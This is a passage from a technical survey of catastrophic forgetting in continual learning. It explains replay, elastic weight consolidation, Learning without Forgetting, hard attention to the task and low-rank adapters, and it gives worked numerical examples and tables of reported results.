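With consolidation, 45% of the usual replay was enough to match the standard method. The model still has to train on all the new examples, so total training falls from 2 units to 1.45, or by just over a quarter. Reducing the replay ratio to 0.45 without consolidation lowered the score by only 1.2 points, so much of the saving was available without the extra phase. Consolidation seems more valuable with the full replay budget, where it added 2.3 points.

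Hickok also averaged the weights from before and after each task. Together with consolidation, this matched the standard 73.8% with 35% of the replay.

Storage is often a smaller problem than computation. At 3,072 bytes per image, the 2,250 stored CIFAR-100 images in the earlier example take up about 7 megabytes, while a vision transformer with 86 million parameters needs about 344 megabytes at 4 bytes per parameter. Cho, Moon and colleagues (2025) argue in *Forget Forgetting* that processor time is the main bottleneck in modern systems. When they allowed enough memory to prevent most forgetting, simple replay outperformed more elaborate methods with a fraction of the computation.

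A buffer of fixed size still covers each task less well as tasks accumulate. A buffer of 2,000 images can hold 200 per task after ten tasks but only 20 after a hundred. *SLE-FNO* (2026) lists this among the drawbacks of replay, along with memory limits and privacy. For example, a hospital that must delete patients' scans after training can't keep even a few of them in a buffer.

### How little old text a language model needs

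Language models may need only a small share of old data to avoid forgetting it. Bethune, Grangier and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection*, pre-trained five models of 41 million to 1.27 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each on 12 kinds of text, with between 300,000 and 30 million tokens, and replaced up to 5% of the training mixture with pre-training text. They conclude that 1% is enough to prevent forgetting of the pre-training data. In one run, 1% came to about 600,000 pre-training tokens by the time the model performed best on the new text.

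Their formula for the rise in loss on the pre-training data makes the claim more precise:

rise in loss = A D^β / ((1 + Bp) N)^α + E

D is the number of distinct new tokens, N is the number of parameters and p is the share of old text. The other constants depend on the kind of new text. Raising p from 0 to 1% divides the first term by (1 + 0.01B)^α. With the fitted constants, that factor is about 2 for Wikipedia, 4 for scientific papers from arXiv and 28 for mathematics problems. Adding 1% old text therefore helps most when the new text differs greatly from the old, but it doesn't remove all forgetting. The constant E, about 0.05, remains even when the model is fine-tuned only on pre-training data, because fine-tuning used a higher learning rate than the end of pre-training.

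The old text also has to be varied, especially for long fine-tuning runs. When Bethune and colleagues limited it to as few as 32,000 tokens, short runs still worked well. Long runs repeated the same tokens many times. The smallest model overfitted them, and its loss on other pre-training text rose.

Longer training may require a larger share of replayed text. *DACP* (2025), which adapts language models to summarising phone calls, mixes 25 billion tokens of general text with 25 billion from the new domain. Its new-domain text is over 800 times as much as Bethune and colleagues used in their largest runs, and their formula predicts more forgetting as D grows. However, the even split was a design choice, so it doesn't establish the smallest share that would work.

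Replaying old text can also help with the new task. *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* (2026) found that including some general text worked better than including none for all three kinds of target data it tested. Replay helped as much as multiplying the amount of target data by 1.87 for instructions, 1.49 for mathematics and 1.09 for code. The gain for code may have been small because the general text excluded code.

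### Replay from generated examples

A model that generates its own examples of earlier tasks doesn't need a buffer of stored ones. This reduces the privacy problem but doesn't eliminate it, because the model can reproduce records it has memorised.

For images, the generator is usually a separate network that must also learn without forgetting. Aljundi and colleagues trained one on handwritten digits alongside the classifier. Replaying its images raised accuracy from 19.0% to 79.3%, compared with 82.1% for replaying 50 stored digits per class. On CIFAR-10, they found generated images unusable, so they stored real images compressed to about a tenth of their size.

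Compression caused a new form of recency bias. In training, all the old images were slightly blurred reconstructions and all the new ones were real, so the classifier learned to use this difference. Test images were all real, so the classifier tended to assign them to the newest classes. Passing the new images through the same compression removed the difference and raised accuracy significantly.

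A language model is already a generator of text like its training data. Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting in Language Models*, freeze a copy of the model before fine-tuning and sample old text from it. They then minimise

total loss = loss on new data + λ × replay loss

The replay loss can be the ordinary next-token loss on the sampled text, or the KL divergence between the frozen copy's predictions and the current model's. If the copy gives three possible next words probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, the next-token loss trains only on the word the copy sampled, while the KL divergence uses all three probabilities. On self-generated text, both losses have the same gradient on average, but the KL gradient is less noisy.

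Marek and colleagues trained a Transformer with 2 million parameters on four tasks in turn: adding numbers, reversing digits, sorting digits and adding modulo 1,000. Accuracy on earlier tasks collapsed completely without replay, but the model forgot none of them when it also trained on examples of those tasks that it had generated itself.

They also fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on about 200,000 examples of Verilog, a language for describing hardware. They generated replay text by giving the model only the marker that opens a document, and it produced passages like those in its pre-training data, such as articles, stories and code. With the KL loss, the model kept almost all of its accuracy on three tests of science and general knowledge. Text from another model's pre-training corpus worked equally well with this loss, but with the next-token loss it caused more forgetting than no replay,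 possibly because the model had to learn an unfamiliar kind of text.

The KL loss requires a frozen copy of the model, which can take far more space than a text buffer. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026) replayed earlier solutions during reinforcement learning. Its largest buffer took 444 kilobytes, while a full reference model would have needed between 1 and 6.2 gigabytes.

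Replay also makes forgetting depend less on the learning rate. Marek and colleagues fine-tuned small English models on Spanish and found that low learning rates reduced forgetting but needed many more steps. When they added replay, they could train at a high rate and reach the same loss on Spanish much sooner, without the forgetting that a high rate otherwise causes.

But replay doesn't increase a model's capacity. Even with the KL loss, a model with 6 million parameters trained on 17,000 tokens per parameter could improve its Spanish only by getting worse at English. A model trained on only 20 tokens per parameter, with the same KL loss, improved its Spanish without getting worse at English. Most of these experiments used models of at most 46 million parameters and a single new task, so it's unclear how soon a large model would reach this limit over a long series of tasks.

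## Regularisation: penalising changes to old weights and outputs

Replay needs old examples, or a model that can generate them. Regularisation methods train on the new task's data alone and add a penalty to its loss:

total loss = loss on new data + λ × penalty

The penalty grows as the model moves away from its state at the end of the old task, and λ sets how strongly the penalty limits that movement. Some methods penalise changes to the weights, others penalise changes to the outputs, and a few designed for Transformers penalise changes to attention.

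### Elastic weight consolidation

Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, introduced elastic weight consolidation, or EWC. It minimises

L(θ) = L_new(θ) + (λ/2) × sum over i of F(i) (θ(i) − θ*(i))²

where θ*(i) is the value of weight i at the end of the old task and F(i) estimates how much the old task depends on that weight. Kirkpatrick and colleagues compare the penalty to a spring that pulls each weight back to its old value, with stiffer springs for more important weights. They expect this to work because a large network has many solutions to any task, and one of them probably lies close to the old weights.

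F(i) is an entry on the diagonal of the Fisher information matrix. As van de Ven (2025), in *On the Computation of the Fisher Information in Continual Learning*, defines it,

F(i) = average over old inputs x of [sum over classes y of p(y|x) × (∂ log p(y|x) / ∂θ(i))²]

A weight has a high Fisher value if a small change to it would noticeably change the model's predictions on old inputs. Near a minimum of the old loss, the Fisher matrix approximates the Hessian, so the penalty is roughly the quadratic term in the Taylor expansion of that loss, with only the Hessian's diagonal entries kept.

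The earlier model with two weights shows which weight moves. Its old loss is 50u² + 0.5v², with the minimum at u = v = 0, so F is 100 for u and 1 for v. Suppose the new task only needs u and v to add up to 1, and its loss is 50(u + v − 1)². With λ = 1, training ends here:

| Penalty | u | v | Old loss | New loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.50 | 12.63 | 0 |
| 100 on both weights | 0.33 | 0.33 | 5.61 | 5.56 |
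| EWC: 100 on u, 1 on v | 0.01 | 0.98 | 0.49 | 0.005 |

Without a penalty, gradient descent moves the two weights, u and v, equally and ruins performance on the old task. An equal penalty on both weights only partly protects the old task and prevents the model from learning the new one. With EWC, u barely moves and nearly all the change is in v.

Kirkpatrick and colleagues saw the same three outcomes on handwritten digits, with the pixels shuffled differently for each task. On a sequence of ten Atari games, a network trained without EWC never reached more than about one game's worth of human-level play. With EWC, the network learned several games, though it scored below ten separate networks trained on one game each. Each test kept the same outputs for all its tasks (ten digits or 18 game actions), so no new class competed with an old one.

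### Where the importance estimate fails

EWC uses only the diagonal of the Fisher matrix, so it ignores how weights act together. Suppose the old loss is 50(u + v)². Both diagonal entries are 100, so with λ = 1 the EWC penalty is 1 for changing (u, v) by (0.1, −0.1), which leaves the old loss at zero, and also 1 for changing them by (0.1, 0.1), which raises the old loss by 2. In a test on a small network, *Continual Learning through Control Minimization* measured how well the diagonal matched the full Fisher matrix, on a scale where 1 means that the two are proportional. The diagonal scored about 0.09, compared with 0.01 for weighting all parameters equally, and EWC reduced forgetting less than a penalty using the full matrix did.

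The estimate also holds only near the old weights. Kirkpatrick and colleagues tested it by adding random noise to the weights of a network trained on one game. Noise in directions that the Fisher matrix rated as irrelevant should not have affected the score, but it lowered the score as much as noise that merely avoided the important weights. EWC therefore leaves free some weights that the old task needs. *Improved Elastic Weight Consolidation as an Optimization Constraint for Continual Learning* (Wiest, 2026) adds that one fixed matrix averages over all old inputs, so it can underrate a weight that matters for only a few of them.

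Another problem is that many implementations compute the squared gradient only for the correct class, so the images that the model has learned best contribute almost nothing to the penalty. For that class's logit, the squared gradient is (1 − p)², where p is the probability the model gives the class. This is 0.16 when p is 60% but 0.0001 when p is 99%. The exact formula gives p(1 − p), which falls much less, from 0.24 to 0.0099. This may be one reason why the exact version worked best in van de Ven's tests. On five CIFAR-10 tasks in the task-incremental setting, a ResNet-18 without pre-training reached 84.9% with the exact version, 83.3% with the correct class only and 69.5% without a penalty. Computing the exact version on just 500 old images gave 84.6%. The best λ can differ by orders of magnitude between versions, so a value copied from another paper may make the penalty far too weak or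 too strong.

Liu and Chang (2026), in *Elastic Weight Consolidation Done Right for Continual Learning*, correct EWC's estimate of each weight's importance by reversing the sign of every logit during the calculation. A class whose probability was near 1 then has a probability near 0, so its gradient is large and EWC protects its weights. Wiest instead divides each image's contribution to the estimate by the squared length of its gradient with respect to the logits, plus a small constant. This also limits the influence of mislabelled examples, which produce large gradients. In a small network with 5% of its labels flipped, those examples supplied 78% of the total importance under ordinary EWC and 5% after Wiest's correction.

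Kirkpatrick and colleagues add a penalty for each finished task. Huszár (2017), in *On Quadratic Penalties in Elastic Weight Consolidation*, showed that this counts early tasks twice, because the weights learned on a later task already reflect the penalties for earlier ones. Suppose task A's loss is lowest when a certain weight is 0, and the losses of tasks B and C are lowest when it is 1, all with a curvature of 1. With λ = 1, the weight settles at 0.5 after task B. During task C, one penalty pulls it towards 0 and another towards 0.5, so it ends at 0.5, whereas joint training would put it at 0.67. A single penalty centred on 0.5, with the curvatures of tasks A and B added together, also gives 0.67, and it needs no more storage as tasks accumulate.

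The total stiffness still grows. In this example, the weight moves half the way towards the new task's best value during the second task, but only a tenth of the way during the tenth task. A single weight would also end up at a compromise value like this in joint training. A large network can use weights that the old tasks don't need, but each task leaves fewer of them. For a simplified linear model of fixed size, *NORACL* (2026) derives that the share of new information EWC can store shrinks as a power law in the number of tasks.

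### Learning without Forgetting

A penalty on the outputs leaves the weights free to move as long as the model's answers stay the same. Li and Hoiem (2016), in *Learning without Forgetting*, use the old model as a teacher. Before training on the new task, they pass each new image through the old model and record its probabilities for the old classes. The new model must then learn the new labels while still giving the recorded answers:

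L = L_new + λ × L_old, with L_old = − sum over old classes i of q(i) log p(i)

Here q comes from the old model and p from the current one, both computed with a temperature T:

q(i) = exp(z_old(i) / T) / (sum over j of exp(z_old(j) / T))

With T = 1 this is the ordinary softmax. Li and Hoiem use T = 2, which turns probabilities of 90%, 9% and 1% into 70%, 22% and 7%. The small probabilities then count for more in the loss, and they contain information about which classes are similar according to the old model's outputs. Other reasonable losses for comparing the old and new outputs worked about as well.

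Li and Hoiem tested Learning without Forgetting on convolutional networks, mostly by adding a single new task with its own output layer. *In Defense of the Learning Without Forgetting for Task Incremental Learning* (2021) extends the method to longer sequences of tasks by adding a teacher loss for every earlier output layer.

The method preserves the old model's outputs only on the new task's images, which Li and Hoiem acknowledge may sample the old task poorly. Suppose the old model has learned to tell cats from dogs, and gives every photograph of a cow 50% for each. A new model that gives 50% for each on every photograph, including those of cats and dogs, matches the old model perfectly on the cows, so the penalty is as low as possible even though the new model can no longer tell cats from dogs. If the new photographs show foxes and wolves instead, the old model's outputs vary from one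 image to the next, and matching them requires some of the features that separate cats from dogs.

*Memory-Free Generative Replay For Class-Incremental Learning* (2021) found this effect among similar old classes, such as boy and girl. The model gave new images similar probabilities for both, and the features of such classes moved closer together during training. This also fits the earlier finding that Learning without Forgetting does worse when each task contains similar classes, since the next task's images then differ more from the old ones. The replay method of Marek and colleagues avoids the problem by using a teacher's predictions on text that resembles the old data.

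### Penalties for Transformers

A penalty can also limit changes to a Transformer's attention maps. *Towards Exemplar-Free Continual Learning in Vision Transformers* (Pelosin, Jha and colleagues, 2022) compares the old and new models' attention scores on the new task's images. It takes the scores before the softmax, QKᵀ / √d, and sums them along the rows and columns of each map. The penalty is the squared difference between the old and new totals, averaged over heads and layers, so individual scores can change as long as the totals stay similar.

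This symmetric penalty also discourages attention to anything new. Pelosin and colleagues therefore propose an asymmetric one, which replaces each difference with

max(0, old − new)

In the earlier two-patch example, the score for the cat's head falls from 2 to 1, and the score for the background rises from 0 to 1.5. If we ignore the summing, the symmetric penalty is 1² + 1.5² = 3.25. The asymmetric penalty includes only the loss of attention to the head, so it is 1² = 1.

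The softmax weakens this protection because the patches' shares of attention must add up to 100%. If the head's score stays at 2 while the background's rises to 3, the asymmetric penalty is zero, but the head's share of attention falls from 88% to 27%.

Pelosin and colleagues trained a small vision transformer with convolutional first layers on ten CIFAR-100 tasks and told it the task at test time. They added each penalty to Learning without Forgetting, which reached 55.9% accuracy by itself. The asymmetric penalty on attention maps raised this to 57.3%, as did the asymmetric form of a similar penalty on the attention layers' outputs. The symmetric form of the output penalty gave 56.9%, but on six ImageNet tasks it scored 0.4 points higher than the asymmetric form. Asymmetry therefore made little difference to accuracy, and protecting attention maps was no better than protecting the layers'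 outputs.

EWC sometimes did worse than plain fine-tuning in these experiments. Pelosin and colleagues suspect that its Fisher estimate is poorly suited to vision transformers. Later results from pre-trained Transformers suggest that the architecture is not the only cause.

Liu and Chang tested their correction on ViLT, a pre-trained Transformer that processes images and text together. They trained it on four tasks in turn: answering questions about images, judging statements about pairs of photographs, deciding whether a sentence follows from an image, and commonsense reasoning.

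| Task | Just after learning (EWC) | At the end: EWC | At the end: corrected EWC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image questions | 67.9% | 18.7% | 33.6% |
| Statements about photographs | 72.9% | 52.1% | 66.5% |
| Sentence and image | 74.6% | 41.8% | 50.9% |

The corrected version learned each task equally well. On statements about photographs, where guessing gives 50%, the model lost 91% of what it had gained with ordinary EWC and 27% with the corrected version. Even so, accuracy on the first task fell by half.

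*Lifelong Learning in Vision-Language Models* (Durrani and Durrani, 2026) adapts EWC to CLIP, which has one encoder for images and another for text. The method computes separate Fisher values for the image encoder, the text encoder and the weights that connect them, and also penalises changes in the similarity between images and captions. Over four captioning datasets, the paper reports backward transfer of −23 points for sequential training, −12 for EWC and −5 for the new method. These figures are weak evidence because the abstract puts the reduction in forgetting at 78% and the results section at 74%, the plotted distribution of Fisher values is simulated, and the paper also reports an impossible 300% reduction in computation.

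### The missing comparisons between old and new classes

Even a perfect penalty would not be enough for class-incremental learning, where a network must also tell apart classes from different tasks. *Regularization Shortcomings for Continual Learning* (2019) gives the example of a model that first learns to tell white cats from black cats, then white dogs from black dogs. A network whose only feature is colour can solve both tasks perfectly without changing anything that the first task needs. But it cannot tell a white cat from a white dog, and a penalty on changes does not train it to do so. *Continual Learning* (2020), a doctoral thesis, includes a proof that no regularisation method can by itself learn to separate classes from different tasks.

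A shared softmax doesn't close this gap, because the correct answer in the second task is always a dog, so the network can raise the dog scores on every image. EWC doesn't prevent this, because the output weights for the dog classes weren't used in the first task, so there are no old values to pull them towards. Learning without Forgetting doesn't prevent it either, because the teacher has no outputs for dogs.

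*On the importance of cross-task features for class-incremental learning* (2021) treats the missing features and recency bias as separate problems. Retraining the output layer on balanced data can correct scores that are too high for dogs, but only if the features already distinguish dogs from cats.

Liu and Chang's results for EWC show how complete the bias towards the newest task can be. They trained a ResNet-18 from scratch on 100 ImageNet classes, split into tasks of equal size, without storing images.

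| Number of tasks | Score if only the newest task were right | EWC | Corrected EWC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20% | 20.8% | 54.8% |
| 10 | 10% | 10.6% | 35.0% |
| 20 | 5% | 5.3% | 17.2% |

Ordinary EWC scored almost exactly what a model would score by getting only the newest task right. The correction helped a great deal, although it doesn't supply comparisons either. It gives high importance to the output weights of the old classes, which probably keeps training from lowering those classes' scores. The scores of the new classes can still rise too far, as in the earlier worked example with frozen old weights, and the correction's advantage shrinks as tasks accumulate.

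Because of this record, *Fishers for Free?* (2025) tested EWC only in the task-incremental setting. It found that weighting the penalty by importance worked significantly better there than weighting all parameters equally. It also found that the running average of squared gradients, which optimisers such as Adam already keep, worked slightly better as the measure of importance than a separately computed Fisher estimate.

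### Evidence from pre-trained Transformers

Pre-training weakens the argument about missing comparisons, because a model that has learned to distinguish thousands of classes may have the features that separate cats from dogs before the first task begins. Wiest's experiments provide the strongest evidence of this. He fine-tuned a pre-trained ViT-B/16 by training small added matrices on ten tasks from ImageNet-R, using ten class orders.

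| Method | Final accuracy | Forgetting, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Sequential fine-tuning | 28.1% | 70.2 |
| MAS | 46.0% | 50.2 |
| EWC | 64.2% | 28.4 |
| Improved EWC | 66.2% | 25.7 |
| Joint training | 82.0% | – |

EWC closed two thirds of the gap between sequential and joint training. The test was probably class-incremental, since 82.0% is close to what joint training reached on all 200 classes in the studies by Zhang and by Rao and colleagues. If so, a penalty alone can remove much of the recency bias in a pre-trained model. The penalty hardly impaired learning new tasks, since the earlier formula gives an accuracy just after learning of about 90% with EWC and 91% without it.

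Missing comparisons could explain the remaining 18 points, but EWC may also have failed to protect the features. The best λ was the largest one tested, so a stronger penalty might have done better. Zhang and colleagues' slow learner scored higher on the same benchmark without any penalty, though its training was different.

The benefit doesn't extend to every Transformer. Wiest also fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B, a language model, on three tasks in all six orders. The model scored 57.0% with EWC, 56.9% with improved EWC and 57.0% with no penalty, compared with 63.9% for joint training. Sequential fine-tuning had caused only 7.6 points of forgetting, so there was less to prevent, but neither penalty closed a meaningful share of the gap to joint training.

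Penalties can work better when another part of the method lets the model compare old classes with new ones. In the survey *Class-incremental learning*, a weight penalty named RWalk had little advantage over other weight penalties when no images were stored, but it outperformed them when the model could also replay a fixed number of stored images. Likewise, the feature penalty of Rao and colleagues performed nearly as well as joint training on bird species when combined with an output layer retrained on artificial features from all classes.

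## Parameter isolation: separate masks, prompts and adapters for each task

A regularisation penalty discourages changes to the weights that old tasks rely on, but a new task can still change them if its loss is large enough. Parameter isolation prevents this overwriting by giving each task weights that later training can't change. However, a network of fixed size runs out of free weights, and a model with separate weights for each task needs a way to select which ones to use.

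### Hard attention to the task

In hard attention to the task, or HAT, each task learns which units of the network to use. Serrà, Surís and colleagues (2018), in *Overcoming Catastrophic Forgetting with Hard Attention to the Task*, introduced the method for networks that were not Transformers, and its "attention" is unrelated to a Transformer's attention layers. For each task, every unit has a learned number e, and the network multiplies the unit's output by a gate:

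a = 1 / (1 + exp(−s e))

When s is large, the gate is almost a switch. With s = 400, the gate is 0.9997 for e = 0.02 and 0.0003 for e = −0.02. A true switch would have no useful gradient, so training starts each epoch with s close to zero, where every gate is about one half, and raises s step by step to 400.

After each task, the method updates a running record of the units in use, which holds the highest value of each gate in any task so far. During the next task, it multiplies the gradient on the weight from unit j to unit i by

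1 − min(record(i), record(j))

If earlier tasks use both units, this factor is zero and the weight can't change. If they use only one, the weight can still change, because the other unit is switched off for those tasks and the weight doesn't affect their outputs. With gates of exactly 0 or 1, the network therefore gives the same answers on old tasks as before. The user must name the task at test time so that the network can apply the right gates and output layer.

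Serrà and colleagues trained a small convolutional network on eight image collections in random order. They scored it with a forgetting ratio, which is 0 for a model as accurate as one trained on the tasks jointly and −1 for a model no more accurate than random guessing. The ratio was −0.66 for sequential fine-tuning, −0.25 for EWC and −0.06 for HAT. Progressive networks, which give each task its own column of units, scored −0.11 although they can't forget, so the ratio also counts failures to learn.

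### How capacity runs out

Suppose two neighbouring layers have ten units each, with 100 weights between them. Each task uses four units per layer. After the first task, each new task reuses one old unit in each layer and takes three new ones.

| After task | Units in use per layer | Frozen weights |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 16 |
| 2 | 7 | 49 |
| 3 | 10 | 100 |

Training on the fourth task can select a new combination of units and adjust that task's own output layer, but it can't change any weight between these two layers. The record also freezes some weights unnecessarily. After task 2, the two tasks use only 31 of the 49 frozen weights, and the other 18 connect a unit that only one task uses to a unit that only the other uses.

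HAT delays this with a penalty on the share of unused units that a new task switches on. In the example, task 2 takes three of the six free units in each layer, so the share R is 0.5. Reusing old units adds nothing to the penalty. A stronger penalty leaves more units free for later tasks but can leave the current task with too few.

Wang, Bo and colleagues (2026), in *AdaHAT*, instead allow small changes to weights that HAT would freeze. They replace the record with a count m of the earlier tasks that use each unit, and multiply the gradient by

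r / (min(m(i), m(j)) + r), with r = α / (R + 0.1)

With the paper's setting of α = 10⁻⁶ and R = 0.5, this factor is about 1.7 millionths for a weight whose units served one earlier task, and a fifth of that if they served five. When no free units remain, R falls to zero and the factor for one earlier task rises to 10 millionths. The method therefore protects widely used weights most, and protects weights less once the free units run out.

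They tested it with a small fully connected network on 20 handwritten-digit tasks, each with the pixels shuffled differently. The last column shows average accuracy, calculated with the earlier formula.

| Method | Final accuracy | Backward transfer, in points | Accuracy just after learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential fine-tuning | 32.6% | −68.1 | about 97% |
| EWC | 52.3% | −42.0 | about 92% |
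| HAT | 67.6% | −0.1 | about 68% |
| AdaHAT | 79.9% | −14.7 | about 94% |

HAT forgot almost nothing but learned the later tasks badly. On a longer series of 50 tasks, its average accuracy began to fall sharply around the eighth task, when nearly all its weights were frozen. AdaHAT lost about 15 points on old tasks but gained far more on new ones. Factors of a few millionths can still cause this much forgetting, probably because the network was trained with Adam, which enlarges the steps of weights with small gradients.

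The protection also failed on 20 tasks from CIFAR-100 with a ResNet-18, where it should have worked. HAT's backward transfer was −45.6 points, not much better than the −54.0 of sequential fine-tuning. The gates may have left some things that change during training unprotected, such as the statistics in the normalisation layers. AdaHAT improved the forgetting ratio only from −0.75 to −0.62.

### Prompts, adapters and low-rank updates

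The usual approach with a pre-trained Transformer is to freeze the whole body and train a small addition for each task. An adapter is a small module inside the frozen blocks. A prompt is a set of learned vectors that the model processes along with the image patches. *GAP-Prompt* (Dang, Bui and colleagues, 2026) describes a common variant that adds half of these vectors to the keys of an attention layer and the other half to its values. The patches can then attend to the prompt, which changes their features.

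A low-rank update, often called LoRA, changes the effect of a weight matrix W without training W itself. The layer uses

W + BA

where B has r columns and A has r rows. For a 768 × 768 matrix, W has 589,824 entries, while B and A together have only 12,288 when r = 8. B starts at zero, so the model initially behaves exactly as before.

For an input x, the layer computes Wx + B(Ax). Ax has only r numbers, so the update responds to at most r directions of the input and changes the output in at most r directions. If Ax is zero, the layer's output is the same as before. Freezing W and training only A and B therefore limits the kinds of damage that training can do, and removing BA restores the original layer exactly. The size of the change isn't limited, because even a rank-1 update can have very large entries.

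This protects earlier tasks better when each task has its own update. Suppose W gives a cat the features (1, 0), and training on the first task produces an update that adds (0, 1), giving (1, 1). If training on the second task changes the same B and A, the update may add (0, −1) instead. The cat's features are then (1, −1), and the first update is lost. With a separate, frozen update for each task, the model can still apply the first one to the cat and get (1, 1).

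Some methods freeze each task's update but add all of them to W. Later training can't overwrite the first update, but it can still change the cat's features. If the second update adds (0, −1), they return to (1, 0). *The Geometry Is the Memory* (Heidari, Veasey and Tepper, 2026) shows that making the updates perpendicular doesn't guarantee protection, because an old input can have a component in the direction the new update responds to, which changes the output for that input. In the paper's own system, removing a penalty that encouraged perpendicular updates changed accuracy by only about a point, raising it on two benchmarks and lowering it on the third.

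### How much a shared low-rank update forgets

*Low-Rank Adaptation Reduces Catastrophic Forgetting in Sequential Transformer Encoder Fine-Tuning* (Pandey, 2026) compared full fine-tuning of BERT-base, a language Transformer, with training a shared rank-8 update to its query and value matrices. The four tasks were judging whether one sentence follows from another, whether two sentences mean the same, whether a sentence is grammatical and whether a film review is positive. The results are averages over five runs.

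| Trained weights | Forgetting, in points | Final accuracy | Accuracy just after learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 19.9 | 64.5% | about 79% |
| Low-rank update | 0.6 | 59.5% | about 60% |

Each task has two possible answers, so guessing gives 50% accuracy, and always choosing the more common answer gives more. The last column, again calculated from the other two, shows that the low-rank model forgot little largely because it had learned little. In separate runs, EWC forgot 15.5 points but ended at 67.0%, above both.

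Pandey also varied how much of the model was frozen. Training only the last block caused 13.2 points of forgetting, and freezing that block's attention layer as well reduced this to 5.2. With all blocks frozen, forgetting was 3.1 points, close to the 2.6 points with a low-rank update in every block. Pandey concludes that freezing the body explains most of the benefit, rather than the low rank. This fits the earlier finding that freezing the bottom layers preserves old answers, but these runs may also have forgotten less because they learned less.

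Adding two more tasks showed the weakness of a shared update. Average forgetting rose only to 5.6 points, but accuracy at judging whether two sentences have the same meaning fell by about 36 points. Forgetting had stayed close to zero through the first four tasks, then jumped with the fifth.

In vision transformers, a shared update can cause more forgetting than full fine-tuning. In *On Catastrophic Forgetting in Low-Rank Decomposition-Based Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning*, Ahmad, Zheng and Cao (2026) trained two models on birds, satellite images of land use, natural scenes and sports, in that order. They tested LoRA and three other compact updates. PiSSA trains the largest singular components of the pre-trained weights, LoRETTA builds its update from a chain of small tensors, and WeGeFT derives its update from the pre-trained weights and shares parameters between layers.

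| Method | ViT-Base: forgetting | ViT-Base: final accuracy | ViT-Large: forgetting | ViT-Large: final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 7.4 | 92.7% | 6.9 | 93.2% |
| LoRA | 14.9 | 86.8% | 2.3 | 96.7% |
| PiSSA | 20.9 | 81.3% | 23.4 | 80.7% |
| LoRETTA | 7.2 | 92.7% | 3.4 | 95.5% |
| WeGeFT | 7.5 | 92.3% | 2.9 | 96.0% |

These models learned their tasks well, unlike Pandey's model. Accuracy just after learning was about 98% with both LoRA and full fine-tuning on ViT-Base. The LoRA learning rate was 0.001, fifty times Pandey's, which may explain much of the difference between the two studies.

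Ahmad and colleagues argue that a small shared update forces tasks to compete for the same few directions, and forgetting with LoRA fell as they raised the rank. But the number of trainable weights can't be the deciding factor, since LoRETTA and WeGeFT trained less than a fifth as many as LoRA on ViT-Base and led to half as much forgetting. PiSSA's poor results suggest that it matters which directions the update changes. The comparison is less clear for full fine-tuning, which was run at a learning rate ten times lower than LoRA's.

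Soutif-Cormerais, Magistri and colleagues (2024) found the opposite effect of rank in an earlier study, *An Empirical Analysis of Forgetting in Pre-trained Models with Incremental Low-Rank Updates*. They trained a ViT-B/16 on cars, flowers, aircraft and birds, learning a new update for each task and then merging it permanently into the weights. The model was given the task identity at test time.

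| Update to the attention matrices | Final accuracy | Forgetting, in points |
|---|---|---|
| None, output layers only | 62.4% | 0 |
| Rank 1 | 70.7% | 8.4 |
| Rank 8 | 65.9% | 16.2 |
| Rank 32 | 56.3% | 27.9 |
| Full matrices | 12.7% | 63.3 |

Here each task starts with fresh matrices, so a higher rank mainly lets it change more of the merged model. When a single update is trained across all tasks, a higher rank also gives them more room to learn without interfering with each other. This difference could explain why the two studies disagree, though neither compared the two designs directly. The collapse with full matrices is also partly due to a learning rate of 0.001, which is high for training a pre-trained body directly.

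Soutif-Cormerais and colleagues also measured accuracy on the 1,000 ImageNet classes from pre-training, which fell from 79.1% to 70.9% with rank 1 and to 49.8% with rank 32. The losses were concentrated in classes related to the new task. After training on cars alone, the most forgotten class was "sports car", and convertibles, minivans and limousines were also among the worst. After training on aircraft, the most forgotten class was "airliner". The researchers suggest that the features of related images move most, while the old output layer stays fitted to their earlier positions. They found no such pattern in a ResNet-50.

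Losing the pre-trained features also makes later tasks harder to learn. A model whose full attention matrices had been trained on cars and flowers reached 30.0% on aircraft, compared with 58.6% for one that started from the original weights. Separate updates avoid this loss because every task can start from the same frozen pre-trained weights. They also take little space. Each rank-8 update in Heidari and colleagues' system takes 1.18 megabytes, so a hundred would take about a third of the space of a vision transformer with 86 million parameters.

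### Choosing the parameters without a task label

In class-incremental learning, the model has to choose a prompt or update from the image itself. Prompt methods often do this with keys. DualPrompt, for example, learns one key vector for each task. At test time it passes the image through the frozen model without a prompt and compares the resulting features with every key. It then passes the image through the model again, using the prompt with the most similar key.

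Prompt selection is often wrong. *Is Prompt Selection Necessary for Task-Free Online Continual Learning?* reports that DualPrompt picked the right task's prompt less than half the time on CIFAR-100. One cause, according to *PROL* (2025), is that two tasks can have similar keys. *PROL* also notes that L2P draws several prompts from a common pool instead of assigning one to each task, but this lets later tasks overwrite the prompts of earlier ones.

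Selecting the right prompts also becomes harder as tasks accumulate. In *PECTP*, Feng, Zhao and colleagues (2024) measured a sharp fall in selection accuracy. They avoid selection by training one set of prompts on all tasks and penalising changes to it, which brings back the risk of overwriting.

Another approach makes a separate prediction with each adapter and selects the adapter whose prediction is most confident. *Semantic-Guided Dynamic Sparsification for Pre-Trained Model-based Class-Incremental Learning* (2026) describes a baseline that selects the adapter with the lowest entropy, a measure of how evenly the probabilities are spread. An adapter that gives 90% and 10% for two classes would be chosen over one that gives 60% and 40%. But an adapter trained only on cows and horses may give a high probability that a cat is a cow. The baseline therefore combines the chosen adapter's logits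 with those of a universal adapter merged from all tasks.

Heidari and colleagues use the frozen body's features instead. For each class they store the mean of these features, and for all classes together one covariance matrix. The score of a task for an image with frozen features f is

score(task) = average over its classes c of N(f; μ(c), Σ)

where N is the density of a normal distribution with mean μ(c) and covariance Σ. Because the body never changes, the stored means don't go out of date as they do when fine-tuning continues. The system averages the updates of the three highest-scoring tasks and makes a second pass with the result.

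| Benchmark | True task ranked first | True task in first three | Final accuracy | Accuracy with the right update supplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, 20 tasks | 88.0% | 96.2% | 88.6% | 96.9% |
| ImageNet-R, 10 tasks | 69.7% | 83.5% | 73.3% | 86.2% |
| CUB-200, 10 tasks | 89.7% | 98.1% | 87.0% | 89.8% |

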